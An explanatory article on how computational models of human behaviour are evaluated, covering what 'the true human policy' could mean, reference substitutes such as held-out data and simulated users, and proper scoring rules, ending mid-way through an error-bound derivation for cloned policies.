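# The "true" human policy: what models of human behaviour are evaluated against

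## What is a model of human behaviour, and why does testing one need a reference?

A model of human behaviour, or human model, is a computer program that takes a situation and returns the probability of each thing a person might do next. AI researchers build human models to predict what people will do, to train assistants that will work with them, to test those assistants without human participants, and to infer what people want from what they do. They range from one-line formulas to language models with billions of parameters.

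Judging whether such a model is accurate requires comparing it with something. The natural reference is the rule that real people follow, but experimenters cannot observe that rule directly. Even if they watch someone repeatedly, they only get a sample of that person's actions. Every test therefore uses a substitute for the rule, and the choice of substitute can change which model scores best.

### Two cooks in a kitchen

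The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error to earn a numerical score. A two-player cooking game is enough to introduce it. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and serve it.

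The state is everything about the kitchen at one moment, including where each cook stands, what each is holding and how many onions are in the pot. An action is what a cook does in a single time step. The six actions are to move up, down, left or right, do nothing, or "interact", which picks up or puts down whatever the square in front allows. The reward is the score, here 20 points to both cooks for every soup they serve. The history is the full sequence of states and actions so far.

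A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. If a cook holding an onion steps towards the pot nine times in ten and otherwise does nothing, the policy for that situation is 0.9 for the step and 0.1 for doing nothing. A human model is a computable policy meant to behave as a person, or a group of people, would.

"Situation" can mean the present state or the whole history. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) let the human policy depend only on the state and the person's goal, to keep the mathematics simple, and then found that a model with a memory of earlier steps predicted their human subjects better. In chess, the position, plus a few facts such as castling rights, determines which moves are legal, but Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chessformer* that players form plans, so their earlier moves help to predict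 the next one.

### Four uses

The simplest use of a model of human behaviour is prediction. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, an existing language model trained further on more than ten million choices that some 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts what a participant will choose next.

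A human model can also serve as a training partner. Reinforcement learning takes far more practice than volunteers would be willing to do, so developers often use self-play, in which a program trains with copies of itself. Self-play has produced superhuman players of Go and chess, and Carroll and colleagues use two toy games to explain why it suits competition better than teamwork. In the competitive game, the program chooses the branch that guarantees it 3 points against a perfect opponent. The human opponent makes a mistake, so the program gets 7 instead. In the cooperative game, the program chooses the branch where a perfect partner would earn both players 8 points. The human partner makes a mistake, and both players get 1, the worst possible result.

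An assistant needs a policy fitted to the partner it will actually have. For a fixed human policy, the assistant policy that earns the highest expected total reward when the two act together is called a best response. A best response to the wrong human policy can be a bad policy. Suppose the most efficient plan in a kitchen is for the human to add the third and last onion while the assistant fetches a dish. An assistant trained for an efficient partner goes for the dish. If the human has also gone for a dish, nobody adds the onion. Training partners of this kind are now used well beyond games. *MIMESIS* (2026), for example, describes simulated users built as practice environments for conversational agents.

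In the third use, the model plays the user in a test. τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, gives a language model a written brief on who the customer is and what they want from an airline or shop, then has it chat with the agent. A program then checks whether the company's database ended up in the correct state. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, note that simulated users in such tests produce the user's side of the conversation and sometimes have the separate job of grading the agent.

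The last use of a human model is reward inference, which works backwards from what somebody did to the wants that would make that behaviour likely. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that it can draw on many kinds of behaviour. If a person switches a robot off when they could have left it running, the robot's plan was probably bad. A neat row of shoes by the door is evidence that someone wanted them neat. Inferring wants from behaviour always requires a human model, so *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) distinguishes the true human policy, which produced the data, from the assumed one that the inference relies on.

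### Two ways to build one

In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) divide human models into those built on the assumption that people act almost optimally for some reward and those built by copying data.

The usual form of the first is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose an action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a) = exp(β · v(a)) / Σ exp(β · v(b)), where the sum runs over every available action b.

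Here v(a) is the value of action a, meaning the reward it is expected to lead to, and β sets how reliably the person picks better options. For example, a cook might choose between fetching an onion (value 2), fetching a dish (value 1) and standing still (value 0).

| Action | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch an onion (value 2) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Fetch a dish (value 1) | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
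| Stand still (value 0) | 0.33 | 0.09 | under 0.01 |

At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the cook comes ever closer to always taking the best action.

Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential formula as the most random way to choose for someone who, on average, gets within a fixed margin of the best reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) derives the same formula by assuming that people perceive each value with random noise of one particular shape and pick whatever looks highest. Other shapes of noise give other formulas, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that these are also plausible models of noisy choice. Convenience is therefore probably a big reason the Boltzmann version has stayed popular. It remains the standard assumption in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that trains chat assistants on people's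 choices between pairs of answers (*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, 2026).

The formula can also be used to infer a person's preferences from their choices. Suppose a guest values either coffee at 1 and tea at 0, or the reverse, and the host considers both equally likely. The guest takes coffee. With β = 1, a coffee lover does this with probability 0.73 and a tea lover with probability 0.27, so the host should now be 73% confident that the guest prefers coffee. With β = 3, the host should be 95% confident, and with β = 0, still only 50%. The guest's choice is the same in all three cases, so the results differ only because the host assumes a different model of the guest.

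Boltzmann rationality needs little data, or none if the reward is already known, and it carries over to new environments. It predicts poorly when people are consistently suboptimal. Laidlaw and Dragan imagine a commuter with three routes to work, of which B is the shortest. For four days the commuter takes A. Anyone who had watched would expect A again on day five, but the standard model still predicts B with high confidence, because it treats each day's deviation as independent noise.

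Behaviour cloning, the basic method of the second family, would also predict A, given enough mornings to learn from. It uses supervised learning to train a model to predict the recorded human action from the situation. The model takes a state as input and outputs probabilities for the actions, and training shifts those probabilities towards what the person did. The method uses no theory of the person's goals. It needs data, usually a lot, from the environment where the model will work, and a cloned policy may fail in a new one. Methods can also combine the families. For example, one that Laidlaw and colleagues tried in 2025 starts from a cloned policy and then searches ahead for actions that earn more reward.

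### Accurate compared with what?

Suppose two models predict a person's choice between two options. Model A gives the options probabilities (0.6, 0.4), and Model B gives them (0.8, 0.2). Which model is more accurate?

If the person really chooses (0.5, 0.5), A is off by 0.1 on each option and B by 0.3, so A is closer. If the person really chooses (0.9, 0.1), the errors swap and B is closer. KL divergence, the more usual measure of the gap between two policies, ranks them the same way in both cases. The models are the same in both comparisons, so the claim that B is more accurate is incomplete unless it states which policy B was compared with.

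Which version of the chess program Maia best predicts human moves depends on which players it is tested on. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) trained nine versions to predict human moves, each on games between players in one band of skill ratings, from 1100 (modest) to 1900 (strong). On players rated around 1900, the version trained on that band matched 52.9% of moves, while the 1100 version did not exceed 50.8% on any band. On players rated around 1100, the order reversed, and the 1900 version matched only 46% of moves, the lowest score of any version on any band.

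A single score is also hard to interpret on its own. Monroe and colleagues report that Maia-3, the newest model in the line, matches 57.1% of moves on a test set where the original Maia matches 51.6%. This is clear progress, but we can't tell from the scores alone how much more improvement is possible, because two equally good players can choose different moves in the same position and a model that predicts only one move cannot match both.

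### Three claims that get run together

When people call a model of human behaviour good, they may mean that it predicts people's actions, that it behaves like a person when it runs on its own, or that it is good enough for some job. Evidence that a model is good in one of these senses is weaker evidence that it is good in the others than it seems.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, separate the first two with a very simple model. A participant chooses between two slot machines 100 times. One machine pays out more often for the first 50 rounds, and the other does after that. An idealised participant stays with the first machine, notices the change a few rounds late, and switches once. The model's only rule is to repeat the last choice with high probability. Given the participant's real choices round by round, it assigns high probability to 98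 of the 99 choices after the first. When it runs on its own, it sticks with its first choice, and any switch it does make is unrelated to the payouts. The model therefore predicts the participant's choices well but doesn't reproduce how the participant responds to the change in payouts, which is what the experiment was about.

Namazova and colleagues found a milder form of this in Centaur, which in some runs never switched machines. They compared Centaur with a simulated learner that followed a known rule, so the result is only indirect evidence of a difference from people. For a second task, which measures whether people explore more when more choices lie ahead, they did have human data, and Centaur's free-running choices also differed from the human pattern. Binz and colleagues had run Centaur on the same task and reported a success, with an average score of 54.1 against 52.8 for people.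 These findings are compatible because the two groups measured different things. Binz and colleagues compared total scores and how strongly players favoured the less familiar machine, whereas Namazova and colleagues looked at how the share of best choices changed from round to round.

Some newer tests measure the two abilities separately from the start. *UserArena* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests simulated online shoppers in two modes. In Replay mode, the simulator is given the real shopper's situation and predicts the next logged action. In Rollout mode, it shops freely until the session ends, so every mistake changes what it is shown next.

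Doing a task well is different from predicting how people do it. Hou (2026), in *S1CogBench*, tested seven openly available models on a card-sorting task with a hidden rule that changes without warning. Nox sorted most accurately but predicted people's choices worse than random guessing among the four options. Minitaur, a model trained on human choices, predicted people's choices best, though only slightly better than random guessing. The accuracy ranking also depended on how the models chose their answers. When Hou had every model take its most probable option, Minitaur sorted most accurately.

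The third claim depends on the job. In a house-building task in the game *Minecraft*, Laidlaw and colleagues found that a cloned model predicted people's actions best but built too slowly, finishing 41% of a house in ten minutes while people finished 80%. The mixed model predicted slightly less well, but it finished 75% and seemed to make the better training partner. A crude model can also be good enough. Carroll and colleagues' cloned cooks predicted real players poorly, but training with them still produced better teammates than self-play did in most kitchens.

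### What researchers compare with

The true human policy is out of reach, so researchers have used at least seven things in its place.

- Recorded behaviour: Binz and colleagues kept a tenth of their participants out of the training data and scored Centaur on the choices those people had made.
- Repeated measurement of the same person: Park and colleagues, whose result *Amadeus* (2026) recounts, scored simulated survey respondents against how consistently the real ones answered two weeks apart, and the simulations reached 86% of that mark.
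- Agreement between people: Zhou and colleagues had three separate groups do the same τ-bench tasks and took the match between groups as the most they could ask of a simulator.
- A human proxy, which is a model trained on human data and then treated as the real human: Carroll and colleagues cloned a second set of cooks for this purpose.
- An artificial human, whose policy the experimenter wrote and therefore knows exactly: Hong and colleagues gave simulated people known biases, such as short-sightedness, and checked what reward inference made of them.
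- A language model playing the user: τ-bench scores an agent by how it does with simulated customers, and readers take the score as a forecast of how it would do with real ones.
- A live trial: Laidlaw and colleagues had real players build houses with their assistants, and Zhao and colleagues checked simulated shoppers against a controlled experiment on a working shopping platform.

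## What could "the true human policy" mean?

The phrase "the true human policy" has no definite meaning until somebody decides what the policy depends on, when to measure it, what counts as an action and which situations it covers. A single chess player has many different policies, depending on these choices. Somebody must also decide whether the policy belongs to one person or to a population.

### What the policy depends on

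In chess, the choice between using only the present state and using the whole history can affect how well a model predicts human moves. In *Otter*, Tarun Kumar S (2026) trained a model that was given the last 20 moves as well as the board. It predicted the next human move 5.24 percentage points more often than a version given only the board, and including the type of game and the time left on the clock added another 2.38 points. Tarun Kumar S calls the board-only assumption "behaviorally wrong", because a player who has just blundered thinks differently from one who is slowly building an advantage.

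A board-only policy is still a perfectly good policy, but it is an average. Taking the clock as the missing information:

P(move | board) = Σ P(clock | board) · P(move | board, clock), where the sum runs over every clock reading.

The average depends on how often each clock reading occurs. Suppose that in a certain kind of position a player blunders 5% of the time when unhurried and 12% of the time when short of time. If the player is short of time in a tenth of such positions, the averaged blunder rate is 5.7%. In a faster tournament, where the player is short of time in half of them, the rate is 8.5%. The board-only policy therefore differs between the two tournaments even though the player's habits are the same.

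Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, measured what this averaging does to a model. They trained two nearly identical networks on the same games but gave only one of them the clock data. When people had less than 5% of their starting time left, they blundered 11.6% of the time. In the same positions, the network with clock data blundered 11.4% of the time and the other one 9.5%. When there was plenty of time left, the network without clock data played worse than people did.

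The policy may also depend on the person's goal (someone trying out a new opening plays differently from someone defending a lead) and on who else is playing. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), about 600 people in Japan and about 600 in the United States each played one round of a game that tempts players to exploit each other, against either a human or an AI. The Japanese participants cooperated about equally with both, while the Americans cooperated less with the AI. How the partner behaves also matters. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026), 1,152 people played similar games, some with AI partners that were selfish, cooperative or fair. Only the fair AI partners got as much cooperation as human partners did.

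A best response assumes a fixed human policy, but people may change how they play once they see how the assistant plays.

### When to measure it

A chess player has several different policies while climbing from a rating of 1100 to 1900, and the Maia results show that a model of the later ones predicts the earlier ones badly. A study of beginners and a study of experts could therefore follow the same person but use different reference policies.

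In principle, a policy that depends on a person's whole history could be one fixed rule covering how they play as a beginner, after 3,000 games, and at the end of a long evening. But nobody is ever in the same history twice. Making a policy depend on more information makes it more plausible that a person really has one, while leaving fewer observations of any single situation.

### What counts as an action

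Suppose a cook makes 10 moves and then stands still for 20 time steps while the soup cooks. If each time step counts as an action, 67% of the cook's actions are waiting. If the whole wait counts as one action, 9% are.

Game researchers have to make this choice, and they make it differently. *Learning by Viewing* (2023), which uses recordings of human play to help test games, counts a pause as an action only if it lasts longer than a threshold the researchers set. In the *Minecraft* recordings used by *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), people touched neither keyboard nor mouse 35% of the time. An early cloned model often did nothing more than 95% of the time, so the researchers deleted idle frames from the data. The rule that worked best removed runs of three or more idle frames and kept the shorter pauses. *CrafterDojo* (2025), which works with recorded play in a simpler survival game, does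 roughly the opposite. It removes idle runs shorter than 20 steps and keeps the longer ones, because a character standing beside a stone may be using it to block a skeleton's arrows. (It also removes everything recorded while the character is asleep.)

Both projects judged their rules by how capable the resulting player was. That is sensible for building a good player, but the cloned model is then no longer trained to reproduce the behaviour in the original recordings.

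*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) argues that even in chess, where the moves are clear-cut, how people play also includes how long they think and when they resign. A model can predict moves well but timing badly. In the most hurried positions in Dziwniel and Lu's data, people moved after 1.2 seconds on average, while the network without clock information predicted 3.1 seconds.

### Which situations it covers

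Developers often leave situations where people behave unusually out of the training data. Dziwniel and Lu note that the Maia models' training data excludes the rest of a game once a player first has less than 30 seconds left. Otter's training data excludes the faster forms of online chess. Claims about how well such models match "human play" are therefore strongest for fairly unhurried play.

At the other extreme, the policy could cover any situation that anyone could construct. A chess player shown a bizarre but legal position would still make a move, so it seems reasonable to say the player has a policy there. This is less obvious for opinions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research to argue that people faced with an unfamiliar question often form a judgement on the spot from whatever the wording brings to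 mind. In one dataset they examined, people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. A complete lookup table of human behaviour would therefore need a separate entry for each wording.

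### When the test changes the behaviour

All of this assumes that the person would behave the same way if nobody were collecting data. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) told some participants that their responses would train an AI to make proposals. Across five experiments, these people changed their decisions to teach the AI to be fair, even when they had nothing to gain from it. Recording their policy also had a lasting effect on it, because they kept up the new behaviour in a later session, after being told that their choices would no longer train anything.

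Telling people that an AI has predicted their choice can also change what they choose. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, offered people two boxes. Box A held $1. They were told that Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted they would take only B, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. Yet 41 of 100 people took only B, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had set its contents. In a larger follow-up, the shares were 42–45% and 15%. None of these experiments used a real predictor.

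In another of their experiments, people played five rounds and saw the result of each. Some faced an AI that always predicted they would take both boxes, and others faced one that always predicted they would take only B. The predictions' accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the rounds. The predictions never changed, but people facing the first AI had moved towards what it predicted. An evaluator who saw only the accuracy figures might have concluded that the model was improving.

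One can always keep the idea of a fixed policy by treating the test as part of the situation, so that people have one policy for when an AI is learning from them and another for when it isn't. A reference collected in the laboratory then describes behaviour in the laboratory, and researchers have to show separately that it applies elsewhere.

### Training people to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to close the gap between people and a human model by changing people's answers, whereas most researchers who find such a gap try to improve the model.

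Their participants learned a driving game in which each move loses 1 point, a coin earns 1 and reaching the destination earns 50. They then watched pairs of short drives, mostly three moves long, and chose between them. Because everyone had learned the same scoring, the experimenters knew what the participants were supposed to value, but not how they would turn those values into a choice between two drives.

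The experiments focus on two possible rules. Under the partial return rule, people favour the drive that scored more points while they were watching, and under the regret rule, they favour the drive that gave up fewer points compared with perfect play. Suppose the destination is six moves away. Drive A goes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up two coins, for a score of −1. Drive B goes three moves towards the destination, for a score of −3. With perfect driving from there, A can finish with at most 42 points and B with at most 44. In the usual exponential formula with β = 1, the probability that the person prefers A is 0.88 under partial return, and the probability that they prefer B is also 0.88 under regret. Both rules assume that the person values points in the same way.

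The researchers tried three ways of moving people towards one rule or the other:

- They displayed each drive's score, or its regret, next to it, without telling people to use the number.
- They taught people to calculate the relevant quantity, gave them practice with feedback, and then asked which drive was higher on it. In one version, people learned the rule in the driving game and then judged drives in a space game with different scoring.
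- They changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

The table shows the percentage of choices that each rule predicted correctly, first in the control group and then in the group pushed towards that rule.

| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
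|---|---|---|---|
| Show the numbers | 39–43 | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Teach the rule | 10 | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Teach the rule, then switch games | 10 | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
| Change the question | 9 | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

Showing people the numbers and teaching them the rule shifted them towards both targets. Teaching people the rule and then giving them a new game produced a statistically significant shift only towards partial return, as did changing the question. The researchers suspect that calculating regret in an unfamiliar game tired people, and those participants did report more trouble focusing. The control group was also already close to the regret rule, which left less room to improve.

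The last experiment added tunnels that sent the car to a random place, and again changed only the question. Neither new wording produced a significant shift towards its target, but one significantly improved the fit of the regret rule, which it wasn't meant to do.

The researchers then inferred the scoring system from the choices, assuming the target rule each time, and checked whether a program that maximised the inferred scores would drive well. In most cases, it drove well more often with the influenced choices than with the control group's. The clearest exception was the group taught partial return in the original game. Their choices fitted the assumed rule much better than the control group's did, but the inferred scores still led to comparatively poor driving. The researchers attributed this to a known weakness of partial return, which can leave the scores underdetermined.

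These results need some caution because the teaching and question experiments had only nine or ten people per group, after checks on attention and understanding removed 19 of 49 people from the basic teaching experiment and 33 of 60 from the basic question experiment. The significance tests also treat each choice as a separate observation, although each person made about 50, so the p-values probably overstate the certainty of the effects. The taught groups were also answering a different question from the control group, so some of their shift may just come from doing the sum they were asked to do.

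Still, the experiments make it hard to say that people have a single policy for turning values into choices. Displaying a number raised the share of people's choices that partial return predicted from about half to three quarters, even though the game and the scoring stayed the same.

### Three views of the true policy

Many researchers treat the true policy as a real disposition that can be estimated from data. They rarely argue for this, but Ghafouri and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback builds it in, by assuming that people have preferences about a chatbot's answers and that their ratings reveal them. The best argument for the view is that models of people can turn out to be wrong. Dziwniel and Lu's network without clocks made too few blunders under time pressure, and redefining the true policy would not change how often hurried players blunder. The driving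 experiments also offer some support. In all four control groups in the table, regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did, although nobody had taught them to favour either. When the researchers asked the taught groups how often they agreed with their rule, on a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. People seem to have already leaned toward regret, and the training worked with or against that leaning.

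Ghafouri and colleagues object that sometimes there is no preference to estimate. One person rated a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. This example came from cases selected for inconsistency, so it isn't evidence of how common such ratings are. Defenders of the standard view can answer that better statistical models of noise would account for such ratings, and that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept the second point for people who are weighing real considerations. But someone with no preference could also pick A 75% of the time by reacting to the order of the answers, and the standard models don't distinguish between the two cases.

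On another view, the true policy is a stipulation, to be judged by how well it serves a purpose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues come closest to this view with an approach they call "prescriptive". They argue that even if developers could perfectly describe how people choose, they might want people to choose by a different rule that is easier to learn from. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, doesn't discuss human policies as such, but illustrates the view most clearly. People who rate a chatbot's answers might be asked to apply the designers' standards, to provide evidence about some fact (including what the community thinks), or to help decide how the system should behave. A rater might find a joke harmless, know that the designers would ban it, and believe that most people would be mildly offended. The correct answer to "Is this offensive?" then depends on which job the rater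 has been given.

Someone who believes in real dispositions can accept all of this. The purpose determines which question to ask, but how people respond is still a matter of fact. Participants who were taught a rule and asked to apply it in the same game departed from it in about a quarter of their choices. People can also reject a stipulated policy, as the lukewarm 4.2 for partial return suggests.

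On the remaining view, the right standard is what people would do on reflection, with their errors removed. In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi defined a person's true preferences in roughly this way, as those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. In AI safety, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal of "coherent extrapolated volition" applies a similar idea to humanity as a whole. The case for this view is strongest when the model is meant to help someone. A chess player who loses a rook with three seconds left didn't want to lose it, and an assistant that infers otherwise is wrong about what the player wanted.

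The difficulty is deciding what counts as an error. In the two-box experiment, someone who reasons only about what their choice can cause should take both boxes. Someone who treats their choice as evidence of what the AI predicted should take only B if they think the prediction is right more than two thirds of the time. At 80%, for example, B alone is worth $2.40 on average and both boxes $1.60. Philosophers have argued about this problem since 1969, so it is optimistic to expect that reflection would bring everyone to the same answer. Naito and Shirado themselves decline to call taking only B irrational. (Participants in the follow-up put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, though, so some who took only B may have been wrong by either standard.)

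The ultimatum game raises the same problem. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) found that people training an AI turned down unfair offers even though accepting would have earned them more. They took this as a sign of intuition rather than deliberation. But someone who cares about fairness might deliberate for an hour and still refuse.

Defenders of the reflective standard can propose giving people time, information and the chance to discuss a question, then recording what they decide. This is probably the best practical version of the idea, but it produces another record of actual behaviour, under conditions that somebody chose.

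### Two correct models that disagree

Suppose a chess player with five seconds left grabs a pawn 70% of the time and defends 30%. Given ten minutes, the same player would grab the pawn 10% of the time and defend 90%. A model that gives (0.7, 0.3) and one that gives (0.1, 0.9) disagree about the most likely move, but each is exactly right about the policy it describes. An opponent preparing for a blitz game needs the first model, while a coach who wants to know what the player understands about the position needs the second.

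Dziwniel and Lu produced something close to this pair with a single network. On the hurried positions, it blundered 11.4% of the time when given the real clock readings and 9.0% when given comfortable ones. They could check the first figure against the players' actual moves, but not the second, because those players never had the extra time.

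## How much can recorded behaviour tell us when the true policy is unknown?

Records of what people did are the easiest reference to obtain for a human model, and probably the most common. Researchers hold out part of the data from training and check how well the model predicts the actions in it. Once they agree on which policy they mean, they can usually tell which of two models is closer to it if they have enough held-out actions, but it is much harder to tell how close either model is.

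### Splitting the score into randomness and error

The standard score is cross-entropy, the average negative log of the probability that the model gave to each action people took. Lower is better. With natural logarithms, the score is in nats, so an action the model gave probability 0.5 scores −ln 0.5 = 0.693 nats, and one it gave probability 0.05 scores 2.996 nats.

Let p(a) be the true probability of action a in some situation, and q(a) the model's probability. The person takes action a with probability p(a), so the expected score is −Σ p(a) ln q(a). Adding and subtracting Σ p(a) ln p(a) splits it in two:

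−Σ p(a) ln q(a) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a) + Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)]

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the true policy. It measures how random the person's choices are and doesn't involve the model. The second is the KL divergence from the true policy to the model. It can't be negative because ln x is never more than x − 1, so Σ p(a) ln [q(a) / p(a)] is never more than Σ q(a) − Σ p(a) = 0. The divergence is zero only when the model matches the true policy exactly.

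Here is an example with three options.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Cross-entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True policy | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.898 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.938 | 0.040 |
| Model B | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.262 | 0.364 |

An experimenter can estimate only the models' cross-entropies, 0.938 for A and 1.262 for B. Both include the same entropy, 0.898, so the difference between them, 0.324, is also the difference between the models' divergences. The experimenter can therefore conclude that A is closer to the true policy without knowing the entropy. This takes a reasonable amount of data, because B scores better whenever the person picks option 1, which is 60% of the time. Over 100 independent choices, A's expected lead is nearly three times its standard error.

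The scores don't show how much A could improve. Suppose a record covers 1,000 different situations, each of which occurs once. People take option 1 in 600 of them, option 2 in 300 and option 3 in 100, and each model makes the same prediction every time. Two very different policies could have produced this same record. If people choose at random in every situation, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, A is only 0.040 from perfect. If some detail of each situation completely determines what people do, and both models miss it, the entropy is zero and all of A's 0.938 is error.

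Researchers could watch people face the same situation repeatedly to tell the cases apart, or they could build a better model. If a new model scored 0.7 on the same data, A must have been at least 0.238 from perfect, but researchers still wouldn't know how much further the score could fall.

The split between entropy and error also depends on which true policy is meant. The chess player who blunders more often when short of time has an average blunder rate of 5.7%, and a model that always predicts that rate has an expected cross-entropy of 0.2186. If the true policy is defined by the board alone, the model is perfect and the whole score is entropy. If the definition also includes the clock, 0.0033 of the score is error.

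Entropy cancels only when both models are tested on the same situations. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that when scores come from different test sets, a forecaster can look better just because its outcomes were easier to predict. Weather forecasters try to correct for this with skill scores, which rescale results so that a simple reference forecast gets 0 and one that names the outcome with certainty gets 1. With uniform guessing as the reference, A's skill in the example is 15%, while even the true policy would get only 18%.

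### Why accuracy can't separate the models

Accuracy is the share of actions that match the model's top choice. Models A and B both put option 1 first, so both have an accuracy of 60%. The true policy also scores 60%, as would a model that gave the three options probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. But B's cross-entropy is worse than the 1.099 that uniform guessing would score, because B gives so little probability to the other two options, which people choose 40% of the time in total.

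The theory of proper scoring rules explains the difference. A scoring rule grades forecast probabilities against the outcome. It is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. Cross-entropy is strictly proper, as the identity above shows. Gneiting and Raftery classify accuracy as proper but not strictly proper, since many wrong forecasts tie with the right one.

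Some natural-looking scores are not proper. One is the average probability that the model gave to the actions people took, without the logarithm. Higher is better, and A gets 0.41, the true policy 0.46 and B 0.56. A model that is certain of option 1 gets 0.60, the best possible score. The same problem arises when researchers sample actions from a simulator's own probabilities and count how often they match the person's, because the expected match rate equals this average probability. A simulator can therefore do better on this test by being less random than people.

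Strictly proper scores can also rank models differently. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the forecast and the outcome, and a model's expected penalty beyond that of the true policy is Σ (p(a) − q(a))². This excess is 0.020 for A and 0.155 for B, the same ranking as before. Model C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01, has an excess Brier penalty of 0.016, slightly better than A's, but its KL divergence is 0.152, nearly four times A's. C assigns a probability of 0.01 to something people do one time in ten, and the logarithmic score gives a large penalty for this.

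Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that different proper scores can rank imperfect models differently even with unlimited data, so researchers have to choose one that suits the application. Cross-entropy seems the better choice if rare actions matter, for example when testing whether an assistant can handle unusual requests. But if the data contain even one action that the model gave zero probability, the whole score is infinite. Cross-entropy also gives no credit for near misses. If a driver slows to 20 mph, a model that put all its probability on 21 mph does as badly as one that put it all on 60.

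### Which way the divergence runs

KL divergence is not symmetric, so swapping its two arguments can reverse a ranking of models. Suppose drivers approaching an obstacle pass it on the left or the right about equally often, and one in a hundred drives straight into it. The "mostly left" model in the table almost always goes left, and the "even" model gives all three actions about equal probability.

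| | Left | Right | Straight on | KL from people to model | KL from model to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly left | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Even | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.93 |

The divergence from people to the model averages over what people do, so it is large when the model gives little probability to common human behaviour. The mostly left model does badly on this measure because it gives almost no probability to half of normal driving. The divergence from the model to people averages over what the model does, so it is large when the model often does things people rarely do. The even model is worse on this second measure because it hits the obstacle a third of the time.

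Cross-entropy on recorded actions contains only the first kind of divergence. Researchers would need to know the true policy to calculate the second, because it depends on how likely people are to take each action the model produces. A low cross-entropy is therefore better evidence that a model allows for the actions people take than that it avoids actions they wouldn't take.

### When the model's own actions decide what comes next

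Everything so far concerns open-loop testing, in which the model predicts each recorded action from the recorded situation, as the simulated shoppers do in Replay mode. In closed-loop testing, as in Rollout mode, the model's actions help determine the situation it faces next.

A model that scores well in the first kind of test may do badly in the second because the record covers only situations that people got into. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) describes how a small error can take a cloned policy into a situation the demonstrators never reached. The policy has no data for that situation, so it is likely to make a bigger error and end up even further from the recorded situations.

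A standard calculation bounds how much reward can be lost this way. It uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. This distance is 0.1 for Model A above and 0.3 for Model B. If two policies are a distance e apart, we can pair up their random choices so that they take different actions with probability e.

Suppose a person and a model start in the same situation, act for T steps, and earn between 0 and 1 point per step. Suppose also that the distance between their policies averages at most e over the situations people reach at each step.

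1. As long as the two have always taken the same action, they are in the same situation. The chance that they first differ at any particular step is therefore at most e.
2. The chance that they have differed at least once by step t is at most e added up t times, or et.
3. Before they differ, they earn the same rewards. Afterwards, their rewards at each step can differ by at most 1, so the expected difference at step t is at most et.
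4. Adding this up over all steps gives e(1 + 2 + … + T) = eT(T + 1)/2.

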